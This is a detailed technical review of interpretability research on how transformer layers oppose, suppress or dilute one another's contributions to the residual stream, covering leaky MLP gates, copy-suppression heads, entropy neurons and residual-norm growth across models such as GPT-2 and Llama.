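Patrawala and colleagues computed the cosine between the contributions of every pair of layers at about 100,000 tokens of WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and averaged the results. They report that adjacent layers partly opposed each other, with a cosine of about −0.2, typical values from −0.3 to −0.15 and a low of −0.4. Layers two or more apart did not oppose each other on average. They found the effect in five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2) but not in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models, and it was strongest in the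 first two-thirds of the layers. They took all of these measurements from ordinary runs, without changing anything.

The individual cosines form two groups, a larger one centred on −0.2 and a smaller one centred on +0.1, so the negative average is not just the result of a few extreme cases. The dip between the groups is at about −0.1, so the researchers count a correction whenever the cosine between two adjacent layers at a token is below −0.1.

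The average seems to be smaller than Patrawala and colleagues report. In their preprint *Closed Gates Leak*, Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026) ran the released code on Llama 3.1 8B, the model used most in the original study. Even over the stretch of layers where the effect is strongest, the mean cosine was −0.12 for the chat version and −0.13 for the base version. Over all adjacent layers it was only about −0.03. The strongest pair, layers 11 and 12, reached −0.21 in one version and −0.23 in the other, so −0.2 describes the strongest pairs better than the average. The effect was also much weaker in some of the other models they measured, including Mistral 7B (−0.03), which belongs to one of the five families.

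Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured the cosine similarity between each layer's contribution and the whole residual stream, rather than the previous layer's contribution. They found that layers switch sharply from erasing existing features to strengthening them around the middle of the network. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) uses the point where this cosine turns positive as one measure of a model's effective depth. Both comparisons show a shift from opposition to reinforcement in later layers.

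### When in training and at which tokens

Patrawala and colleagues used published copies of the OLMo models, saved during training, to check when the effect starts. After 5 percent of OLMo 7B's training, adjacent layers showed no consistent opposition. After 21 percent, or about half a trillion tokens, opposition had begun in the middle layers, and it then strengthened and spread. Two OLMo 2 models showed the same pattern. The effect therefore doesn't come from the architecture alone, and it appears before the model is trained to chat. In the smaller OLMo-1B, Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that the average cosine turned negative much earlier, between 33 and 64 billion tokens.

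Patrawala and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B write 100 long texts and counted the corrections at each token, meaning how many of the model's 31 pairs of adjacent layers fell below −0.1. Numbers, dates, brackets and punctuation ranked high, and ordinary content words ranked low. The token "202" averaged 16.7 corrections and a line break 12.4, against 7.6 for "sustainability". The marker that opens every text had none. Digits and punctuation also ranked near the top in Gemma 2 2B.

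Some entries near the top of the Llama list are weaker evidence than they appear. "Jul" and "Today" each occur exactly 100 times, once per text, and their correction counts never vary. They probably come from a date line that the software adds to the start of every conversation, in which case each is one observation repeated 100 times.

The researchers suggest that corrections are most common where a token's meaning depends on the words around it. For example, "202" could begin a year or end a price, whereas "sustainability" means much the same thing everywhere. If so, tokens later in a text should receive more corrections, because they have more context to draw on. In 2,000 long WikiText documents, each additional 1,000 tokens of context was associated with about one more correction per token. This is a correlation, and many other aspects of a token's processing may also change with its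 position.

MLPs do most of the cancelling, because they oppose both the MLP and the attention of the previous layer, while attention opposes only earlier MLPs. The contributions of different attention sublayers tend to point in the same direction.

### What happens when the earlier contribution grows or shrinks

A negative cosine alone doesn't show that the later layer is responding to the earlier one, because both might be reacting to the same older signal. To rule this out, Patrawala and colleagues changed only how much of layer $i$'s contribution $a$ reached the next layer. They replaced that layer's input with

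$$x_i + (1+\alpha)\,a$$

where $x_i$ is the stream before layer $i$, and moved $\alpha$ from −1, which removes the contribution, to 1, which doubles it. They then measured the cosine between $a$ and what the next layer wrote.

The opposition grew almost linearly with the contribution. When the contribution was absent, the cosine often turned positive, mostly in the earlier layers, meaning that the next layer wrote some of the missing content itself. The researchers note that this may be self-repair and unrelated to the correction. In either case, the next layer is responding to the one before it, so a shared input can't be the whole explanation.

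A straight line also implies that, within this range, the next layer opposes strong and weak contributions alike, in proportion to their size. Beyond two or three times the normal size, the opposition weakened in most of the cases they sampled. They suggest that the mechanism saturates, but normalisation alone could produce the same levelling-off.

A cosine depends on everything else the next layer writes, so it can't show how much of the earlier contribution disappears. Dam and Gopalakrishnan measured this more directly. They removed the previous layer's contribution, $v$, from the input of the next MLP alone and compared what the MLP wrote with and without it. This splits what the next layer writes along $v$, as a fraction of the length of $v$, into three parts:

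$$\frac{\text{amount written along } v}{\lVert v \rVert} = A + C - D$$

Here $A$ is what attention writes along $v$, and $C$ is what the MLP writes along $v$ when $v$ is missing from its input. The damping $D$ is how much less the MLP writes along $v$ because $v$ is present. The next layer opposes the previous one when $D$ is larger than $A + C$.

In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, $A$ is close to zero, $C$ is 0.15 and $D$ is 0.28. The MLP adds 15 percent of the previous contribution's length in the same direction when that contribution is absent, and subtracts 13 percent when it is present. This matches the change of sign in the scaling experiment. The response was also roughly linear here. When the researchers halved the contribution or increased it by half, the response typically deviated from a straight line by about 13 percent of $D$.

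The table gives the averages for seven of the models measured. The controlled cosine leaves out the first token, the five dimensions with the largest values, and anything a layer adds equally to every token.

| Model | Written along the previous contribution anyway ($A + C$) | Damping ($D$) | Raw cosine | Controlled cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.14 | 0.28 | −0.118 | −0.127 |
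| OLMo-1B | 0.14 | 0.32 | −0.168 | −0.170 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.14 | 0.18 | −0.026 | −0.035 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.10 | 0.15 | +0.083 | −0.052 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.19 | 0.12 | +0.063 | +0.031 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.20 | 0.36 | −0.105 | −0.155 |
| GPT-2 | 0.32 | 0.14 | +0.220 | +0.148 |

These numbers make the two exceptions less puzzling. Patrawala and colleagues had guessed that GPT-2 and Phi-3 lack the effect because both have dropout, a training technique that randomly sets some values to zero, after each sublayer. But GPT-2 does damp the previous layer's contribution. It also writes even more in the same direction for other reasons, so the layers reinforce each other overall. Phi-3-mini has weak opposition, but a component common to all its tokens hides it in the raw cosine. Neither finding tests the dropout idea directly, but they leave less for it to explain.

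Some recent models are also exceptions. OLMoE is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its many small MLPs. Its adjacent layers mildly reinforce each other. Dam and Gopalakrishnan found reinforcement at every pair of adjacent layers in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which is also a mixture of experts.

### Whether the correction is selective

A layer could oppose the previous one by removing the same fraction of everything it wrote, or it could erase some parts and leave others alone. Patrawala and colleagues used the layer's Jacobian $J$ to distinguish these. They replaced it with the symmetric matrix

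$$\bar{J} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(J + J^{\top})$$

whose eigenvectors are all at right angles to each other. If one of them has eigenvalue $\lambda$, then adding one unit to the stream along that direction makes the layer write about $\lambda$ units along it. The layer may also write something at right angles to the direction, which the eigenvalue ignores.

They took 50 cases with correction and 50 without, where the two contributions had a cosine near zero. In each case they found the 50 eigenvectors that accounted for most of the earlier layer's contribution and recorded their eigenvalues. In the cases with correction, the eigenvalues clustered around −1 and +0.5, so the next layer was erasing some strong components of the earlier contribution and reinforcing others. If it had removed a uniform 20 percent of everything, all the eigenvalues would have been −0.2. In the cases without correction,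 the eigenvalues had a single peak at 0.

These 50 directions hold only a little over 15 percent of the contribution's variance, so the result doesn't describe most of the contribution. The linear approximation is reasonably good, with an error of about 5 percent for changes of up to a tenth of the contribution. The published summaries differ on whether the corrected or the reinforced subspace is larger. Patrawala and colleagues' 2025 NeurIPS abstract describes a small corrected subspace, while the 2026 version of the paper describes the reinforced subspace as the smaller one.

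The propose-and-reject hypothesis holds that a layer writes several candidate features, and the next layer, which has gathered more context through its attention, removes the wrong ones. For example, at the token "202" at the end of "1,808,202", one layer might write features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove "hundred" and "thousand" because the earlier digits show that the number is in the millions. If models work this way, a strong signal could be a candidate that the next layer will remove.

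The researchers say they did not test this hypothesis. A test would have to identify the candidate features at a token like "202" and check whether the next layer removes the wrong ones more than equally strong right ones. The eigenvectors in the Jacobian experiment have no known meanings, so nobody can tell whether the erased directions were mistakes.

### Gates that leak

Dam and Gopalakrishnan trace most of the damping to something much less clever. Most current models have gated MLPs, in which each neuron measures the normalised stream $z$ along two directions instead of one. The MLP's output is

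$$m = \sum_k \phi(g_k \cdot z)\,(u_k \cdot z)\,d_k$$

where $g_k$ is neuron $k$'s gate direction, $u_k$ is its ordinary input direction and $d_k$ is its output direction. The gate controls how much of the input reading the neuron passes on. With the most common gate function, SiLU, a gate reading of +3 multiplies the input by about 2.9. A negative reading closes the gate, but not fully, because SiLU is slightly negative there. A gate reading of −1 multiplies the input by −0.27.

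Suppose a neuron both reads and writes along the "France" direction. It strengthens that signal when its gate is open and subtracts a little of it when the gate is closed. At any token, between 62 and 83 percent of gates are closed, and in the layers the researchers examined, 53 to 91 percent of neurons write at least somewhat along the direction they read. Each closed gate removes very little, but together they shrink most of what the MLP reads. In all ten gated models, these neurons accounted for most or all of the damping.

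The researchers also tested this by training Qwen2.5-0.5B on another 249 million tokens while gradually reducing the negative part of its gate function to zero. The average cosine between adjacent layers rose from −0.184 to +0.021. In a copy with the same extra training but an unchanged gate function, it ended at −0.170. In Llama 3.2 1B, the average rose from −0.222 to +0.148 with the altered gate function and ended at −0.181 in the copy without it. Both altered models predicted text less well than their copies, with losses 6 and 12 percent higher, so the change did some damage that the extra training had not repaired.

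This is strong evidence that leaking gates sustain the cancellation in these two models, but not that every model needs them. Pythia-160m has no gates, yet its adjacent layers oppose each other through active neurons that write against what they read. Neurons of that kind also produced nearly all of OLMo-1B's average damping when its cosine first turned negative, and closed gates became the main source later in training. Small models trained from scratch without the negative part had about a third of the usual damping, but none of the small models reached the point of cancelling, with or without it.

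### A second look at selectivity

If closed gates shrink nearly everything, the next layer may not be specifically suppressing the previous layer's contribution. Dam and Gopalakrishnan checked this by comparing that contribution with one the previous layer made at a different token. A layer that corrects its predecessor's mistakes should not specifically remove this unrelated contribution. In all ten gated models, the MLP damped the other token's contribution slightly more than the actual one. Random directions were damped by nearly the same amount as the actual contribution.

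They then repeated the Jacobian experiment on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with the original text and method of selecting cases. The two clusters appeared again, with 37 percent of the eigenvalues below −0.75 and 29 percent above +0.25. But the contribution from another token also had many eigenvalues in these ranges, 41 percent in the lower and 16 percent in the upper. Overall, the layer opposed a small addition along the real contribution by 34 percent of its size, along the other token's by 35 percent, and along a random direction by 31 percent. In the cases with a cosine near zero, all three figures were about 13 percent, so the cases with correction differ in that the layer shrinks everything more.

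Both papers report that a layer treats some directions very differently from others. In the gated models, roughly a quarter to a third of directions grow and the rest shrink, which is a form of gating. But the newer results undermine the inference that this gating is rejection, because a layer that treats any contribution this way is not responding to errors in the previous layer's output.

The repeated experiment still gives some evidence of selection. Of the real contribution's main components, 29 percent were on reinforced directions, compared with 16 percent for the other token's contribution, and the gap runs the same way in all eleven models. A layer may therefore preferentially keep parts of what the previous layer wrote at that token, even though it doesn't preferentially remove it. Dam and Gopalakrishnan also say that their tests examine directions, and that testing whether layers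 single out particular features would require a dictionary of features. The propose-and-reject hypothesis is still possible, but the Jacobian experiment no longer gives much reason to believe it.

### Why a layer would undo its predecessor's work

Elhage and colleagues suggested that layers may cancel earlier output to clear room in the residual stream. Patrawala and colleagues point out that this doesn't explain why most of the cancellation comes from the very next layer, since any later layer could clear the information after many layers had used it.

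If MLPs damp everything they receive, that would explain why opposition is strongest in the next layer, even if no layer targets the previous one's output. Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that the MLP two layers after a contribution damps it 90 to 95 percent as strongly as the next layer's MLP does, relative to its size. The total opposition is smaller two layers later because the layer in between has usually removed part of the contribution and attention adds more in its direction. The average cosine between contributions two layers apart was still negative in five of the ten gated models.

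Patrawala and colleagues also considered normalisation as an explanation. When a sublayer's input is normalised, its output can't depend on the length of the stream, so it may write too much and the next layer may then remove the excess. But Gemma 2 normalises each sublayer's output as well as its input, and OLMo 2 normalises only the output. Normalising the output should make overshooting less likely, yet both models show strong opposition.

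### Steering and sparse autoencoders

If each layer counteracts most of what the previous layer adds, this affects steering, in which researchers change a model's behaviour by adding a feature's direction to the residual stream. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic had to use up to ten times a feature's highest natural value to steer Claude 3 Sonnet effectively. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that the added signal has to exceed what the next layer can cancel.

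These figures don't easily explain why an experimenter would need to steer a feature at ten times its usual maximum. Opposition weakens once a layer's whole contribution is two or three times its normal size, but one feature is a small part of that contribution, so raising it tenfold might barely change the total. The loss at one layer is also too small, because if the next layer removes 30 percent of a signal, the experimenter needs to start with only about 1.4 times as much. Seven such layers in a row would leave 8 percent, which would be enough to explain a factor of ten, but only if every layer shrank that particular direction and none rotated it or added to it. Patrawala and colleagues propose steering along directions that the next layer leaves unchanged, which would test this explanation, but they haven't tried it.

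They suggest something similar about sparse autoencoders. When Templeton and colleagues had a language model rate an autoencoder's active features, it rated more than half as irrelevant or only vaguely related to the text. Some of those features might be candidates that the next layer would remove. Researchers could check this by testing whether poorly rated features shrink more in the next layer than well-rated ones of the same size. Paulo and colleagues found that transcoders, which learn to predict a component's output from its input, gave more interpretable features than autoencoders. Patrawala and colleagues think this may be because a transcoder can represent a correction as a response to its input. According to Dam and Gopalakrishnan, a transcoder trained on a gated MLP also learns the general shrinkage from closed gates, so some of what looks like a correction of a particular feature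 may be this general shrinkage.

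## The case that late components hold down the leading prediction

The damping Dam and Gopalakrishnan measured affects almost anything in the residual stream. Some components close to the output are more selective and lower the logit of the token the model is about to predict. Researchers first described these components in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, and the most detailed accounts of how they work still come from that model.

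### Heads that write against the right answer

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced how GPT-2 Small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. The model gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated one in 99.3 percent of 100,000 examples, and the average difference across all of them was 3.56.

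Several heads in the earlier layers detect that "John" is a repeat. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 use this to steer the attention of later heads away from "John". Three later heads, the name movers, then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. The name movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, which are in the tenth and eleventh of the twelve layers because layers and heads are numbered from zero. To check that these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated each head's output if it attended fully to a given name. The name's logit was among the five highest more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

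The researchers found the name movers by patching. They replaced the part of each head's output that goes directly to the logits with its value from a sentence containing three unrelated names. This reduced the model's preference for "Mary" when they patched the name movers, but increased it for two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, so these heads had been suppressing the right answer. Both attend to names as the name movers do, but write the negative of what they attend to. With the sign reversed, they pass the copying test 98 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues named them negative name movers and speculated that they help the model hedge its predictions. Early results suggested that similar heads are active in other tasks.

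The researchers then ablated all three name movers together, but the preference for the right name fell by only 5 percent because other heads took over. Of the eight heads that now had the largest direct effect, four had closely resembled name movers before the ablation, two had copied both names equally, and two had favoured the repeated name. These backup heads make it risky to judge a component's importance by removing it. The negative heads may also have contributed to the recovery by suppressing the right name less when there was less signal for it. The section on undisturbed models discusses this interpretation.

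### Copy suppression, step by step

A head that lowers the right answer looks like a mistake if one studies only sentences about Mary and John. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 10.7 (L10H7 in their notation) on ordinary web text and found that most of its behaviour follows one rule.

One example is the saying "All's fair in love and war". After "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers predict "love" because it has just occurred and text often repeats words. L10H7 then attends to the earlier "love" and lowers the logit of "love", which leaves "war" as the better candidate. If the earlier layers predict a word that doesn't occur in the context, the head has no earlier occurrence to attend to and has little effect.

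The mechanism needs two properties of the head's weights. Let $w_s$ be the unembedding vector of token $s$, and let $m_s$ be the vector that the model holds at a position where $s$ occurred, approximated by what the first MLP makes of the token's embedding. The head scores that position by comparing $m_s$ with the current, normalised stream. If the earlier layers predict $s$ with strength $c$, the stream contains $c\,w_s$, which adds

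$$c\; w_s^{\top} W_{QK}\, m_s$$

to the score. The matrix $W_{QK}$ holds the weights that decide where the head attends. If the position then receives attention weight $a_s$, the head changes the logit of $s$ by about

$$a_s\; w_s^{\top} W_{OV}\, m_s$$

before the final normalisation. Here $W_{OV}$ holds the weights that decide what the head writes. Copy suppression requires the first product to be large and positive and the second to be negative, for nearly every token.

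McDougall and colleagues computed both products for all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, which does not require running the model on any text. When the stream contains only the prediction of one token, the head usually attends most strongly to that same token. In about 85 percent of cases, the token the head attends to is among the ten whose logits fall most.

They also tested the rule by ablating everything L10H7 does except copy suppression. They kept the head's attention only to the few context tokens that the stream predicted most strongly, and kept only the part of its output that lowered those tokens' own logits. They then measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original ones, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The predictions moved 23.1 percent as far as they did with the whole head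 ablated, so the restricted head accounted for 76.9 percent of L10H7's effect.

This is the clearest known case of a strong earlier signal triggering its own suppression, because the prediction directs the head's attention. L10H7 lowers "love" more when the prediction is stronger, but not proportionally. Suppose the other positions together carry as much weight as a single position with a score of 4. Raising the score for "love" from 0 to 4 increases its attention weight from about 2 to 50 percent, and a score of 8 brings it to 98 percent. Beyond that, strengthening the prediction hardly increases this head's suppression.

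Some heads look like copy suppressors but aren't triggered by another head's output. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), a study of toy models that sort lists, found a head that attends to the same tokens as a copying head but suppresses them. The two heads work in parallel, so the suppressing head doesn't receive the copying head's output.

### Lowering confidence without choosing a token

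A model can also hold down its leading prediction without identifying which token it is. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied a few neurons in the last MLP of GPT-2 Small that have large output weights but barely change any logit directly. Training penalises large weights, so these weights should have shrunk unless they were useful.

GPT-2 Small's unembedding, which converts the residual stream into logits, multiplies about a dozen directions in the 768-dimensional stream by almost zero. Entropy neurons write almost entirely along these directions. Their output increases the stream's length, so the final normalisation divides everything else by a larger number. This moves the logits closer together and makes the probabilities more even, which raises their entropy.

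For example, suppose the stream has length 100 and the two leading tokens have logits of 10 and 7. If a neuron adds a vector of length 75 at right angles to the rest of the stream, the length becomes 125 and every logit shrinks by a fifth, to 8 and 5.6 for these two. The first token still leads, but its probability, considering only these two tokens, falls from about 95 to 92 percent.

Stolfo and colleagues tested this explanation by fixing each neuron at its average activation, first with the final normalisation free to adjust and then with its divisor held constant. Holding the divisor constant made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six entropy neurons it made the effect on the model's loss much smaller, and in some cases almost eliminated it. An analysis that splits the logits into one term per component and ignores normalisation would therefore miss most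 of what these neurons do.

An entropy neuron scales all the logits uniformly, but how strongly depends on the context. The researchers gave GPT-2 Small sequences of 100 tokens, each repeated once. The model became much more confident on the second copy, and one entropy neuron, 11.2378, became more active. When they capped the neuron's activation at its average on the first copy, entropy fell by up to 70 percent, so the neuron had been keeping the model from becoming even more confident.

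They also traced the neuron's activity back to induction heads in earlier layers, which detect repeated text, find what followed last time and predict it again. Disabling one of these heads, L5H1, considerably reduced the neuron's activity, and disabling two more brought it close to its level on the first copy of the text. So the heads that produce a confident prediction also activate a neuron that moderates it. Unlike L10H7, this neuron doesn't need information about which token is in the lead.

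The same study describes token frequency neurons, which raise or lower tokens' logits according to how common the tokens are. One in Pythia 410M lowers the logits of common tokens and raises those of rare ones. This makes the model less confident, apparently because it otherwise predicts common tokens more often than they occur.

Entropy neurons also appear in models from other families, including Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. Later work has narrowed what they explain. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) ablated the three strongest in GPT-2 Medium and confirmed that they mainly affect entropy. Removing a model's normalisation disables these neurons and makes the model overconfident, but their absence doesn't fully explain the overconfidence. Even after ablation had made the entropies match, a difference in loss of about 2 percent remained. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*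 (2025) compared base models with versions trained further to serve as assistants. The two had largely the same entropy neurons, so these neurons can't account for the difference in confidence.

### What the suppression is for

Calibration is the explanation with the most direct support. A model is well calibrated if the tokens it gives a 90 percent probability are right 90 percent of the time. Suppose a copied token is right that often and only one other token is possible. If the model gives the copied token 99 percent, its average loss is about 0.47. If it gives 90 percent, the loss falls to about 0.33. Training therefore rewards a component that lowers an overconfident prediction, even though the component slightly increases the loss whenever that prediction is right.

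Neuron 11.2378 has this profile. It slightly increases the loss where GPT-2 Small is right and prevents very large losses where the model is confidently wrong. In one passage, the model wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron reduced the error. McDougall and colleagues likewise concluded that L10H7 improves the model's calibration overall, though it lowers the probability of the right answer in sentences about Mary and John.

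It is less obvious why the earlier components don't write a weaker prediction. One possible reason is that heads in the same layer can't read each other's output. Name movers 9.6 and 9.9 both copy "Mary", and neither can adjust for what the other adds. A head in a later layer receives their combined output and could correct the total. This would explain why the suppressing components are so close to the end, but it is an inference from the architecture that the experiments on L10H7 don't test.

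Another explanation is that the heads exist to prevent naive repetition, such as "All's fair in love and love". Larger models must also avoid repetition when a question has several right answers, such as a request for cities in a country. They have to promote the answers they have learned while suppressing those they have already given. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) examined how attention heads do this over three successive answers, and found that most heads do a moderate amount of both. So these models do suppress repeats, but mostly without heads that specialise in it as L10H7 does.

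The order in which the parts develop during training also fits this explanation. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) tested saved copies of Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters on sentences like the one about Mary and John. Early in training, all three went through a phase of favoring the repeated name, which is the wrong answer. The smallest was right only 31.7 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50. At that point, a group of its heads was already copying the repeated name, but the head that suppresses that name in the finished model put less than 1 percent of its attention on the name's second occurrence. A thousand training steps later, that share was 85 percent, and the model had begun to recover.

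Dahiya and Blondin then transplanted the head's final weights into the early model without changing anything else. Accuracy rose to 68.7 percent, and to 89.3 and 81.0 percent in the two larger models. This is good evidence that the head's learned suppression can correct excessive copying. But they don't know why copying develops first. Suppression may become useful only once there is copying to suppress, or the training data may determine the order.

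Unlike L10H7, the Pythia heads lower the wrong name. Both might follow the same rule, lowering whichever name the earlier layers predicted more strongly. Alternatively, the Pythia heads might respond to the repetition of "John", in which case they would lower it even if the earlier layers had never predicted it. Varying the strength of the early prediction while keeping the sentence the same would distinguish these two explanations.

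Suppression could also be a by-product of training. Wang and colleagues hypothesized that dropout during training might have produced the backup heads, but this doesn't explain why the negative heads lower the right answer's logit even when no heads have been removed. A more relevant hint comes from the list-sorting models, where one head handled a smaller and smaller range of numbers as training went on, then switched to copy suppression. A head may therefore take on copy suppression after losing its previous role, although it still seems to help by adjusting the dominant copying head.

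The best-supported purpose of entropy neurons is calibration. In the heads, calibration is hard to separate from avoiding repetition, because naive copying often causes overconfidence, and a head that reduces one will usually reduce the other.

### Suppression in larger models

Work since 2025 has found similar suppression in larger models, usually as one influence among several. Some studies give a model a statement that contradicts a fact it has learned, then check whether it repeats the statement or recalls the fact. Certain attention heads make the model more likely to recall the fact. *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?*, a 2025 attempt to reproduce three earlier studies, concluded that the heads do this through general copy suppression. On this account, they suppress whatever the model would otherwise copy, without identifying it as false, and this makes the model more likely to recall the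 fact.

Negation is another test, because the word "not" can make the leading answer wrong. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) identified five heads in layers 25 to 34 of Google's Gemma 3 12B that seemed to suppress the original answer. On 1,540 pairs of prompts, the researchers left the negation in the prompt but reset the heads' outputs to the values they had without the negation. This undid 21.4 percent of the change in preference between the two answers, compared with an average of 2.1 percent for random sets of heads. In the 4B model, the figures were 29.5 and 12.0 percent.

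One of the five heads, L31H13, behaves much like a copy suppressor. Resetting only what it wrote in response to the answer's own tokens raised the original answer's log-probability by 0.129, making it about 14 percent more probable, and slightly lowered the alternative's. The effect is specific but small. Because the comparison is between prompts with and without negation, it shows that context gates the head, but not whether the head would respond more to a stronger prediction.

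*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) also found that attention in the middle layers mainly promotes the negated idea and only weakly suppresses the original answer. When that answer was "Europe", for instance, the attention outputs suppressed related tokens such as "Europeans". Such related tokens appeared in somewhat more than 30 percent of examples.

The least favourable evidence comes from prompts that tell a model not to use a particular word. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) added up what each late sublayer contributed to the forbidden word's logit. Attention in the last three layers pushed against the word, and pushed harder than it did without the instruction. But the MLPs pushed towards the word in every late layer. At layer 27, for words that the model was very likely to say anyway, the averages were:

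| Outcome | MLP | Attention | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model avoided the word | +9.7 | −1.2 | +8.5 |
| The model used the word | +12.4 | −0.8 | +11.6 |

Attention cancelled about 12 percent of the MLP's contribution when the model succeeded and about 6 percent when it failed. The strength of the MLP's push towards the word differed more between the two cases. So a late component can hold down the leading prediction while the layer as a whole strengthens it. Some late MLPs lower the top token instead, as described in the later discussion of the Hydra study.

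Researchers can also look for suppression between individual features. An attribution graph breaks one model response into features and estimates how much each raised or lowered the others, so a negative link marks suppression. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a user asks a question, features that lead the model to say it can't answer are active by default. If the question is about someone familiar to the model, such as Michael Jordan, other features suppress them and the model answers.

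This link in a production model clearly suppresses a refusal that would otherwise win, but it responds to the familiar name, not to the strength of the refusal signal. Attribution graphs in their original form are also poorly suited to finding copy suppression, because they treat each head's attention pattern as fixed. They can show that a head lowered "love", but not that it attended to "love" because earlier layers had predicted it.

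## The case that early signals fade as the stream grows

Copy suppressors and relay heads act on particular signals, but later layers may neither amplify nor suppress most of what the early layers write. On this view, those signals lose influence only because the residual stream around them keeps growing.

### Growth in GPT-2 XL

In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the norm of the residual stream grows by about 4.5 percent per layer between layers 5 and 41. A signal that later layers leave unchanged keeps its size, so its share of the stream falls 4.9-fold over that stretch. If the stream grew at this rate through all 48 layers, a signal that started at 10 percent of the stream's norm would end at 1.2 percent. The norm also grows exponentially over long stretches in many other models, though it falls with depth in some of EleutherAI's.

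The architecture alone would not make the stream grow at a steady percentage. Each sublayer receives a normalised input, so layers with equally large weights would all add vectors of about the same length. If those vectors were at right angles to one another, the norm would grow roughly with the square root of the number of layers, by a factor of 2.9 between layers 5 and 41. In GPT-2 XL, however, later layers add longer vectors. The weights that determine what attention writes grow with depth at about the same rate as attention's output. In layers 30 to 43, the MLPs' outputs also lengthen with depth, even when the MLPs are given random vectors of a fixed length.

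One proposed reason early signals fade is that normalisation makes old information easier to overshadow than to cancel. To cancel a signal, a layer must write its exact negative, but normalisation hides the signal's absolute size. A signal of size 10 in a stream of norm 100 looks the same after normalisation as one of size 12 in a stream of norm 120. A layer that subtracts 10 in both cases removes the first signal but leaves 2 units of the second. If the layer instead writes new information slightly larger than the old, it doesn't need to match the old signal's size exactly.

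This is a guess about why training produces the growth, and the difficulty it describes applies only to exact cancellation. In the example, the layer still removes five-sixths of the second signal. Training could also fit a layer's weights to the typical norm at its depth. The first position in a text offers some support for the guess. It always holds the same marker and has nothing before it to attend to, so its norm is completely predictable and signals there should be easy to cancel. The norm at that position follows an irregular curve instead of growing steadily.

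Patrawala and colleagues later found no opposition between adjacent layers in some model families, including GPT-2, so GPT-2 may show fading in an unusually pure form. Even in GPT-2, the 8.3-fold figure applies only to a signal that later layers do not change. A contribution at right angles to the stream would have to be about 30 percent as long as the stream to lengthen it by 4.5 percent. The actual contributions are shorter than that, so they must point partly along the stream. Some of the growth therefore comes from enlarging signals already in the stream, and those signals fade more slowly or not at all.

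### How far back layers read

If early contributions fade, a late layer should depend mostly on recent ones. Researchers tested this on GPT-2 XL by letting each layer read only what the previous $k$ layers had written. The model's loss was almost 9 for very small $k$ and fell towards its normal value of 3.14 as $k$ increased, with the steepest fall between 10 and 25 layers. GPT-2 Small seemed too shallow to show a limit on how far back its layers depend on earlier ones.

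Layers in GPT-2 XL therefore use information that is at least 10 to 25 layers old. We would expect this from the growth rate alone. At 4.5 percent growth per layer, the stream from 10 layers ago is 64 percent as long as the current one, and the stream from 25 layers ago is still a third as long. Removing that much would disturb a layer even if it never selected any particular old signal.

The test probably makes the limit look shorter than it is. With $k$ at 25, the first 25 layers have no older contributions to lose, so the test covers only about half of the model. One could apply the limit only from layer 20 upwards and compare values of $k$ up to 20, but that would leave the lower layers untested.

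### Removing and swapping whole layers

Earlier experiments had suggested that most layers depend little on any single other layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that only the first layer was crucial, and that deleting any other barely raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark deleted single layers and swapped adjacent ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The altered models kept 72 to 95 percent of their original accuracy, except when the change involved the first layer or, in Pythia, the last.

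Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one. If layer 12 relied heavily on what layer 11 had just written, swapping them should do serious damage. So neighbouring middle layers seem to do much of their work in parallel. Lad and colleagues suspect that the residual connections let a model behave like many shallower networks whose outputs add up.

This fits the fading view, since each contribution is a small part of the next layer's input, but it fits redundancy and self-repair equally well. More direct support comes from the MLPs' output vectors, which grew with depth and were longest in the final layers in all 11 models that Lad and colleagues measured, as expected if later layers overshadow earlier ones.

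### What each half of Llama 3.1 70B adds

The most detailed measurements come from *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, which mostly studies Llama 3.1 70B, an 80-layer model. Csordás, Manning and Potts ran the model on maths word problems from the GSM8K benchmark and divided the length of each layer's contribution by the length of the stream it was added to. This ratio was fairly steady through the first half of the model, dropped sharply around the middle, especially for attention, and rose again in the last few layers.

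The drop also slows the fading of early signals, because a layer that adds little to the stream dilutes them only a little. Suppose every contribution is at right angles to the stream. After 40 layers, a signal that later layers leave unchanged keeps only 18 percent of its original share if each contribution is 30 percent as long as the stream, but 82 percent if each is 10 percent as long. An early signal that survives to the middle of Llama 3.1 70B may therefore hold its share quite well from there until the last few layers.

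The cosine between the contributions and the stream, however, is near zero in the first layer, mostly positive for a short stretch after it, and then mostly negative until about the middle of the model, where it turns positive. Csordás and colleagues interpret a cosine of zero (a right angle) as writing something new, a negative one as erasing and a positive one as strengthening. If they are right, signals in the first half don't only fade as the stream grows, because the layers there also remove content.

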